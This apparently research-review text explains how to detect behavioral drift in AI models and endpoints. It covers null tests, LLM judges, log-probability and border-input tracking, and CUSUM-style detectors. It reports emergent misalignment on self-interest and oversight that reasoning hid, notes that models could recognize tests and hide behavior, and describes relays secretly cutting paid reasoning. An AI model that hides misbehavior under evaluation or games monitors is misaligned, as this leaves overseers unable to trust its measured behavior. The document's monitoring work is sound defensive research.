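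Every version answers every question twice, and the null test compares the two sets of answers. Both sets come from the same model, so they are interchangeable and the expected difference is zero. Kaplan (2026) points out in an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, that this is true however biased the judge is. A difference reliably different from zero therefore indicates a fault in the test. Kaplan used a similar control while developing that instrument and found two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

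In the drift study, Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, a typical pair of samples differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

Two samples taken in the same session can't reveal noise that arises between sessions. Readings of the same original model varied by up to about 3 points across server instances. One gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position, so unclear answers probably caused much of it. A good null test for the negotiator would keep the agent the same and vary everything else that will differ between March and October, including the day and the server.

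Kaplan also divided the noise by source. When the classifier rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision much more than improving the classifier would. That is correct for random errors, but rescoring would not reveal a mistake that the classifier makes every time.

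The minimum detectable drift depended on the model. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions. Because its answers varied so little, Kaplan could detect a drift as small as about 3 points. Qwen with reasoning off was aligned about 85% of the time, and Llama about 63%. Their answers varied more, so the minimum was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point drift would take 50 to 140 stems instead of 30. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

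The negotiator's 70% is in the middle of the scale, where noise makes small changes hard to detect. Changes in very rare behavior are also hard to detect, because they are tiny. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

### When a test finds no change

Suppose the engineers play 353 games on each date and cooperation falls from 70% to 66%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 9.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.8, so it would be wrong to report that the agent has stayed the same.

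An equivalence bound summarizes this uncertainty as the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, here ±9.8 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the analyst tests for a fall and for a rise separately, each at the 5% level. If the company had decided beforehand to tolerate a change of up to 5 points, this test would not justify keeping the old score. Even if the agent had cooperated in exactly 70% of games both times, the bound would be ±5.7 points, so 353 games are too few to establish stability to within 5 points.

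A change can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether models perform equally well in both languages, with a margin of 10 points set in advance for what would count as a practical difference. Four models showed a statistically detectable gap, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so they counted as equivalent. For the negotiator, a 10-point margin would be generous, since a change within it could reduce the company's kept deals by 5 points.

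### A drift that reasoning hid

To check that the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan deliberately caused some by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The comparison version received the same amount of training on correct answers only, which separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers changed on self-interest, a subject unrelated to medicine.

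| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on (points) | Qwen, reasoning off (points) | Llama (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost unchanged, with an equivalence bound of ±2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same model's rate of aligned answers was 30.4 points lower than the comparison version's. The difference also appeared in medical advice itself. On questions held back from training, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

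Kaplan could detect a drift of about 3 points with reasoning on and roughly 8 points with reasoning off. The more precise test, with reasoning on, still missed the change because there was almost no drift in that setting, and a test's precision describes only how well it measures behavior in the setting tested. By contrast, the 4.7-point drift at 25% harmful may be real but is within the noise.

Even brief reasoning hid most of the drift. When Kaplan capped the reasoning of the 75% version at 256 tokens (word fragments), the drift fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with filler, such as repeated dots, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though this result is less certain.

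Kaplan considers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning moves every version toward 100% aligned, which limits how much the versions can differ, although this can't explain a 30-point gap. The model doesn't appear to have been concealing bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

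Discarding unfinished replies may have made the drift look smaller. After fine-tuning, Qwen often used up its token limit before answering, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% version then showed a drift of 4.4 points instead of 1.2.

Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, and argues that the results with reasoning off show what training did. But if the negotiator always reasons at length, the test with reasoning on better predicts how it will behave with clients. Testing with reasoning off still matters because operators shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a company that had tested only one setting would not know what to expect from the other. The size of the effect also varies. Extended thinking barely changed cooperation in the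 two models that Affonso tested both ways.

Kaplan tested only two open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The drift came from deliberate fine-tuning rather than a vendor's update, all the questions were in chat format, and most doses had only one training run each. Kaplan also did not test a model that recognizes a test and hides its behavior, which would be a problem for any behavioral measure.

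### Why an average can hide a change

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dispositions. The overall score was 2.6 points lower for the version of Qwen trained only on harmful advice than for the original, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so it gave no sign of drift. But the scores for self-interest and acceptance of oversight worsened by about 18 and 16 points, although the change in acceptance of oversight was only borderline significant.

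Averaging across dispositions shrinks the effect of a change in any one of them. If seven dispositions count equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2.6 points. Averaging within a single disposition does the same. The 27-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 in the final round of Affonso's games could move a ten-round average by at most 2.7 points. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found a similar effect in monitoring software. When quality fell slightly on a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same resources.

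Scoring seven dispositions separately, with an independent test of each at the 5% level, gives a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by seven, but detecting a fall from 70% to 60% then takes about 560 games per disposition instead of 353.

Kaplan instead used the broad test to choose two dispositions, then wrote new questions for them. On these, the harmful training lowered the self-interest score by 12 points rather than 18. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate. A team that reports only the worst of its seven scores, without a second test, will tend to exaggerate the drift.

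### When a judge's errors cancel out

Software records every move in a prisoner's dilemma, so the test needs no judge. If the company tests the agent in free-form negotiations, an AI judge might read each transcript and decide whether the agent cooperated. Kaplan argues that this judge can be imperfect, because its biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change.

This is only partly true. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate θ and the rate p that the judge reports:

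p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Here q₁ is the probability that the judge recognizes cooperation and q₀ the probability that it recognizes defection. If both stay constant, the last term drops out when the engineers subtract one date's measured rate from the other's, but the factor in front of θ remains and shrinks the measured drift. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true fall from 70% to 60% is measured as a fall from 72% to 66%. The direction is right, but detecting the smaller difference takes about 928 games per date instead of 353.

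If the judge's error rates change with the agent, the measured change can even be in the wrong direction. Suppose the updated agent defects more politely and the judge now recognizes only half of its defections. Cooperation still falls from 70% to 60%, but the judge reports a rise from 72% to 74%. A null test would not reveal this, because both of its samples come from the same version and share the same style.

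*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which AI judges ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but two judges each put it about 12 points behind. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Two versions of one model probably differ less than two unrelated models, but a company can't assume that its judge grades both versions equally accurately. It can check by having people label a sample of transcripts from each date and comparing the judge's error rates on the two samples.

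The choice of judge also affects the level of a score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in a safety benchmark's average score, measured as variance, to differences among three AI judges. Kaplan's 2% to 16% is compatible with this finding because it measures how consistently one judge grades the same reply. A different judge might have put the negotiator at 60% or 80% in March, so the company should not compare a March score from one judge with an October score from another.

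A new version of a judge model counts as a different judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. Engineers can correct for a uniform shift in leniency, but they cannot recover distinctions that the judge no longer makes. They therefore need to look at individual grades as well as averages when they compare two judges on stored transcripts.

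Li suggests regularly having the current judge grade a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since the items never change, a lasting shift in their grades means the judge has changed. If the vendor has withdrawn the old judge by October, the engineers can have the new judge grade the March transcripts too, provided it still distinguishes cooperation from defection.

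## How can a user tell that the model behind an interface has changed?

A user can detect many changes by sending a model the same short prompt at regular intervals and testing whether the pattern of answers has shifted. The cheapest check of this kind costs about 14 cents a year. It can detect a change at the endpoint, the address where a provider serves the model, but it can't show whether the model has become less cooperative. It also misses changes a company makes to its own agent while the endpoint stays the same.

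### Why a fixed name is not enough

Developers sell dated "snapshots" of their models, and customers treat them as frozen. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested this using a label that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the server configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 labels. Four of the names were dated snapshots, and each returned between 37 and 163 different labels. No label accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's replies. OpenAI now marks the label as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

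The label is useless for identifying a fixed system, but its variety doesn't prove that the models behaved differently. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of one of the same snapshots, GPT-4o from August 2024, between June and December 2025 and detected no change. The two periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that many label changes have little effect on what the model writes, so comparing the outputs themselves is a better check.

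### Comparing two samples of output

Suppose engineers collect replies to the same prompts in March and again in October. A two-sample test measures how strongly the replies contradict the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies two-sample testing to language models.

For a single number, such as the length of a reply, engineers can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

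D = maxₓ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)|.

Here F(x) is the share of replies with a value of x or less. If 40% of the March replies and 55% of the October replies have at most 100 words, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 replies from each month, an unchanged model would produce a D above 0.06 about 5% of the time.

For whole texts, engineers can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two replies are:

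MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

The replies p and p′ are from March, q and q′ are from October, and E is the average. The result is positive when replies from the same month resemble each other more than replies from different months do. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choice of tools, with a similarity of 1 for the same choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise. If the negotiating agent's cooperation on one client brief fell from 70% to 60%, the result with this kernel would be 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02.

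A permutation test shows whether a distance of that size could be due to chance. The engineers pool the replies from both months, shuffle them into two random groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "March" and "October" are arbitrary, so the real distance should be similar to those from the shuffles.

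Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test can also detect a change when the prompts are about a different subject. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code for only 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time using prompts from Wikipedia.

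Audits of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 cost less than $1 each. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, although only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimization that alters outputs. The audits compared each endpoint with a reference model rather than with its own earlier outputs. Users of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, can make either comparison. They can also use the test in *DiFR* (2025), which checks how the reference model ranks the tokens the endpoint chose. Users of closed models need a sample of outputs they saved earlier for comparison.

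### Log-probability tracking

Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, usually for the top 5 to 20 candidates. Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times in each of the two periods.
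3. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list.
4. Average each candidate's log probability within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average these differences to get the test statistic.
6. Run a permutation test to get a p-value.

Log probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token. Suppose an update lowers one candidate's probability from 50% to 45%. By the previous section's formula, someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 1,560 replies from each period to detect this reliably. The log probability moves from −0.69 to −0.80, which may be visible in a handful of replies. One reply isn't enough, because the values fluctuate between identical requests as servers handle different mixes of traffic. The replies can all come from the same arbitrary prompt,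 because fine-tuning or quantization typically affects all of a model's weights.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to compare methods. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

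| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. Its 95% interval (0.864 to 0.958) overlaps widely with the algebra benchmark's (0.802 to 0.944). Model equality testing scores lower than Gao and colleagues' results might suggest because TinyChange includes much smaller changes, down to a single step of fine-tuning, which may be too small for a user to care about.

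The yearly costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A test with ten replies per period therefore needs ten hours of data after a change, and getting a faster answer means paying for more requests. Access is the greater limitation, because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

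### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. Testing each one hourly at the 5% level would have produced over 200 false alarms a day, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The table shows each provider's total monitoring time, summed across its endpoints.

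| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
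| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

If changes occurred at random at the overall rate, about 40% of endpoints would change at least once between March and October. This estimate is rough because some endpoints changed repeatedly and the strict rule probably missed small changes. The figures for single providers are even less certain. For example, detecting no changes at OpenAI's endpoints is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

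Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. Publishing the weights evidently doesn't guarantee that a hosting company will keep serving them the same way.

After noticing some changes, the researchers asked some providers about them in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so all 37 changes remain suspected.

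### Border inputs

When an endpoint returns only text, users can look for prompts where the model's top candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and bases a method named B3IT on them.

A model gives each candidate token a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that depend on the temperature T. When only two candidates matter, the probability of the first is

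p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

If the scores are tied, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises to only 50.2%, but at 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a tiny change in the model obvious in its answers. When one token is clearly ahead, lowering the temperature instead hides small changes, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise grows without limit for almost any change if the top scores are tied, and shrinks to zero if they aren't.

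Exact ties between a model's top answers should almost never happen, but rounding and server fluctuations make them fairly easy to find. B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different answers. It samples each of the kept prompts 50 times to build a baseline. Each later check samples only five of them, three times each. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to an evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time, but would do so on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

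On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, far more than return log probabilities.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the 2025 monitoring, but the newer monitoring covered a sample weighted toward cheap endpoints and used a different rule. One of the eight changes was confirmed by the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, so users could have learned of it without a statistical test. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with 14 billion parameters.

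### Changes that affect only some replies

A provider may change the model for only a fraction of requests, for instance during a gradual rollout. Faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured how small a shift in a mixture of two models' texts a test can detect. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to features such as word count and sentiment. To check for false alarms, they compared two halves of each model's output on one feature, the text's predictability under an older model, and found none. They also mixed texts from two models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts per sample,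 the test on word count detected a shift of 3 percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point shift 84% of the time but never a 1-point shift. A sample that large came to about 6 million tokens for the newer model, so few users would run this check every hour.

The same approach can detect a change to the system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write 3,000 book reviews with its normal prompt and 3,000 more after adding a line that called it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", preceded by an instruction to ignore that line. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1. Calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but nobody could tell from the lower scores which line the researchers had added.

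### Checking that the model reasons as much as the user paid for

Many users reach models through relays, companies that pass requests on to the developer. A relay that charges a fixed fee can save money by quietly requesting less reasoning than the user asked for. The user still gets the right model, but it can behave differently at a different setting, as Kaplan's fine-tuned models did.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, send a relay the same problem twice in random order, once at the effort the user pays for and once at a lower effort. If the relay reduces the higher setting to the lower one, both requests run at the same effort, so either answer is equally likely to be better. The auditor tracks how often the paid-for answer wins with an e-process, a measure of evidence that starts at 1, and certifies the relay only if it reaches 20. This threshold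 keeps the chance of certifying a cheating relay below 5%. Seven wins in a row raise the e-process to about 32.

The method worked on 20 of 27 models. It failed on GPT-6 Astra, among others, because the researchers found no automatically graded problems on which more reasoning reliably helped. In a controlled trial on the 20 models, they certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones. They then ran 89 audits of seven commercial relays. The relays failed 20 of the audits, and six of the seven failed at least one. The researchers classify nine failures as downgrades and 11 as upgrades, in which the relay apparently ran cheap requests at a higher effort and could bill for more tokens.

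Some of these verdicts are convincing. One relay's answers from Gemini 4 Argon were almost all wrong at both settings, although the model got every problem right at the higher setting on an honest channel. Other verdicts are doubtful, because a failed audit shows only that the evidence for honest service was too weak. Two relays serving GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.90 at the paid-for setting, and they scored 0.70 and 0.72 at the lower one. The researchers call one a downgrade and the other an upgrade, but such similar scores are better evidence that the rule is unreliable in close cases.

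Comparing two requests sent at nearly the same time also avoids relying on an outdated baseline. On an honest channel, the accuracy gap between low and high effort for Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 over four dates in October and November 2026. With only 28 to 50 pairs of requests per date, chance may explain part of this range.

### What an alarm is worth

A monitor can correctly detect a change that has nothing to do with the model's dispositions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the answers to 800 short requests every few hours. In controlled trials, it detected a switch to different serving software as quickly as a switch to a different family of models. In December 2025, it raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to other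 hardware after a machine failed. At another company, DeepInfra, almost every check in November 2025 triggered an alarm, which is too often to help a user decide when to repeat a test of cooperation.

One of the changes that log-probability tracking flagged at Chutes was probably even more trivial. The tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

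The size of a change in output is also a weak guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the same models on a coding test, the distance between their outputs explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. None of these detection studies measured cooperation, so they don't show how often an alarm coincides with a change in cooperation.

Users can choose a less sensitive check. *KBF* (2026) compares greedy answers, for which the model always picks the most likely token, and reports that changes in deployment change these answers far less often than they trigger model equality testing. However, a check designed to ignore minor changes may also miss a small change in the weights.

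The opposite failure is more dangerous for the company with the negotiating agent, because an agent's behavior can change while its endpoint stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in its coding agent in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of the agent's messages. Users complained that the agent had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic confirmed that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, so a user sending "x" to the API every hour would have seen nothing unusual.

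A dishonest provider could also recognize a monitoring prompt and answer it with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that attaches signed proof of the exact configuration to each reply. This would expose any change to that configuration, but the provider would have to cooperate, and the necessary equipment is not yet in place for commercial AI.

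To monitor the negotiator, the company should send its checks through the same provider, account and settings as the agent, and keep its own record of every change to prompts, tools and memory. If a check raises an alarm or the record shows a change, the company has reason to replay the games, because only new games can show whether the agent still cooperates 70% of the time. If neither shows a change, the model and the agent's setup are probably much the same, but suppliers may still have learned to exploit the agent, which no check of the endpoint would detect.

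## How do drift detectors work on a stream of behavioral scores?

A drift detector updates a running statistic whenever a new score arrives and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. Unlike the two-sample tests in the previous section, which compare two finished batches, a detector can raise the alarm while scores are still coming in. CUSUM, the detector with the strongest mathematical guarantees, would detect a rise in the negotiating agent's defection rate from 30% to 40% after about 300 games on average. No detector was best in general in benchmarks from 2026. If the agent learns as it works, the engineers also have to choose which earlier scores to use as the baseline, based on what kind of change they want to detect.

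In the examples below, the engineers replay 100 games a week and record whether the agent cooperated or defected in each. The calculations treat the games as independent.

### The Shewhart control chart

Walter Shewhart's control chart comes from factory quality control. It compares each new measurement with two limits,

μ ± kσ,

where μ is the baseline mean, σ is the standard deviation and k is usually 3. For the negotiator, μ is 30 defections per 100 games and σ is 4.6, so the limits are 16.3 and 43.7. A week with 44 or more defections triggers an alarm, as does a week with 16 or fewer.

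An unchanged agent would cross the upper limit about once in nine years. If the defection rate jumps to 60%, the first full week after the change will almost certainly trigger an alarm. If it rises only to 40%, each week has about a 24% chance of triggering one, and the average delay before an alarm is about 420 games.

The engineers choose k and the batch size. A larger k means fewer false alarms but slower detection, while larger batches make small changes easier to see but delay each result. The chart's weakness is that it uses only the latest batch. Three weeks in a row with 42 defections each would raise no alarm, although an unchanged agent would almost never produce them. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this "information loss". They also report that, for a given false-alarm rate, the chart has the highest chance of detecting a change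 at the moment it occurs.

### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954. It solves the Shewhart chart's problem by adding up evidence over time. The engineers choose two rates in advance, the baseline and the changed rate they want to detect. After each game, they update the sum:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[P₁(xₙ) / P₀(xₙ)]).

Here P₁(xₙ) is the probability of the latest result at the changed rate, and P₀(xₙ) is its probability at the baseline rate. A defection is more likely at a 40% rate than at 30%, so it adds ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.288. Cooperation is less likely, so it subtracts about 0.154. The sum never falls below zero. Without this floor, months of good behavior would make the sum very negative, and defections after a later change would have to offset that before the detector could raise an alarm.

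The table follows the sum through eight games, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | D |
| Sum | 0 | 0.288 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.575 | 0.421 | 0.709 |

When the agent defects 30% of the time, the sum falls by an average of 0.022 per game, so it keeps returning to zero. If the agent defects 40% of the time, the sum rises by an average of 0.023 per game.

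The remaining choice is the threshold. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives a simple rule: a threshold of ln γ keeps the average number of observations before a false alarm at γ or more. For 1,000 games, the threshold is ln(1000), or about 6.9. An agent starting from zero would have to defect 25 times in a row to reach it directly. The expected delay after a real change is approximately

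ln γ / I,

where I is the average gain per game after the change, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the negotiator, I is 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or 0.0226, so the delay is about 306 games. That is roughly three weeks.

The rule is very cautious. By a closer approximation, the average wait for a false alarm is about 50,000 games, or more than nine years of weekly testing. A company that could accept a false alarm every 1,000 games could lower the threshold to about 3.1 and cut the delay to about 100 games. Xie and colleagues illustrate the danger of setting the threshold too low with a simulated stream whose mean shifts slightly after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

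At the higher threshold, false alarms for a rise are about as rare as on the Shewhart chart, and CUSUM detects the rise to 40% sooner. This advantage has a mathematical basis. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter, no detector can have a worst-case delay shorter than ln γ / I, apart from terms that become negligible (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024). Later work showed that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal. These results assume independent observations and known rates before and after the change.

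In practice, the engineers don't know the new rate. If defection rises to only 35%, the sum rises only slowly on average, and the alarm takes about 1,000 games, still far fewer than the Shewhart chart's 2,500. If defection jumps to 60%, the alarm comes after about 60 games. This CUSUM never detects a fall in defection, so the engineers need a second sum to detect decreases.

An error in the baseline can do more damage. If the baseline comes from only 100 games, it could easily put the agent's defection rate at 30% when the true rate is 33%. An unchanged agent would then trigger a false alarm after about 3,500 games on average, instead of about 50,000. Even with a perfect baseline, a CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas an e-process limits the chance of ever raising one.

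### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test is a relative of CUSUM that doesn't require the engineers to specify the new rate. They score a defection as 1 and cooperation as 0, then calculate

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average of all scores up to game i and δ is a tolerance for differences too small to matter. The alarm sounds when mₜ rises more than a threshold λ above its lowest value so far. A larger δ or λ means fewer false alarms and a longer delay.

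When the detector misses a change, it is usually because the running average has gradually absorbed it. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and defection rises from 30% to 40% after 100 stable games. At first each game adds 0.05 to the sum on average, but the running average climbs too, and after another 100 games it reaches 35%. By then the sum has risen by an expected total of about 2, which is too small to stand out from the noise, and from there it tends to fall. If the same change came after 1,000 stable games, the expected rise would peak at about 19.

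The engineers can avoid this problem by fixing the average at its baseline value of 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.049, Page-Hinkley is then the same test as the CUSUM described above, but in different units, so a CUSUM threshold of 6.9 corresponds to a λ of 15.6.

### DDM

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors how often a classifier makes mistakes. After i predictions, the error rate is pᵢ and its standard error is

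sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

The method stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two levels:

- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min

At the warning level, the software starts saving new examples. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, the software trains a new model on them. If the error rate falls back instead, the software treats the warning as a false alarm. The multipliers 2 and 3 are tuning choices, and the approximation behind them needs more than 30 observations.

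DDM can monitor defections directly, but it is better suited to monitoring forecasts. Suppose the company predicts that the negotiator will keep a deal if it cooperated in the test game and break it if it defected. With the figures from the first section, 19% of these forecasts are wrong at validation. If the link between test and conduct weakens, the error rate rises to 40%, even though the agent still cooperates in 70% of test games. If this change comes after 200 deals, DDM would reach the drift level about 75 deals later. The company would also have to wait to learn how those deals turned out.

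Gama and colleagues assume that a classifier's error rate falls while its environment is stable, because the classifier is still learning. A fixed behavioral test has no such learning curve. A more serious problem is that pᵢ averages over the whole history, so the longer the scores have been stable, the more slowly DDM detects a change. If DDM monitors defections and the rate rises to 40% after 1,000 stable games, DDM needs about 450 more games to reach the drift level. After 10,000 stable games, it needs more than 1,000.

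In the original experiments, DDM reduced a neural network's error from 35.1% to 0.2% on one artificial dataset with sudden changes. On the only dataset with gradual changes, the network's error fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, though a decision tree's fell by almost half. These figures measure the benefit of retraining the model, not how accurately DDM detects drift. DDM also raised no alarm on census data that should have been stable, which is encouraging but limited evidence, since it comes from a single dataset.

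### ADWIN

All the methods so far need either a fixed baseline or an average over the whole history. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a detector, ADWIN, that adjusts the length of its own history. It keeps a window of recent scores and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many points. It signals a change if, for any split, the two averages differ by more than

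√[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

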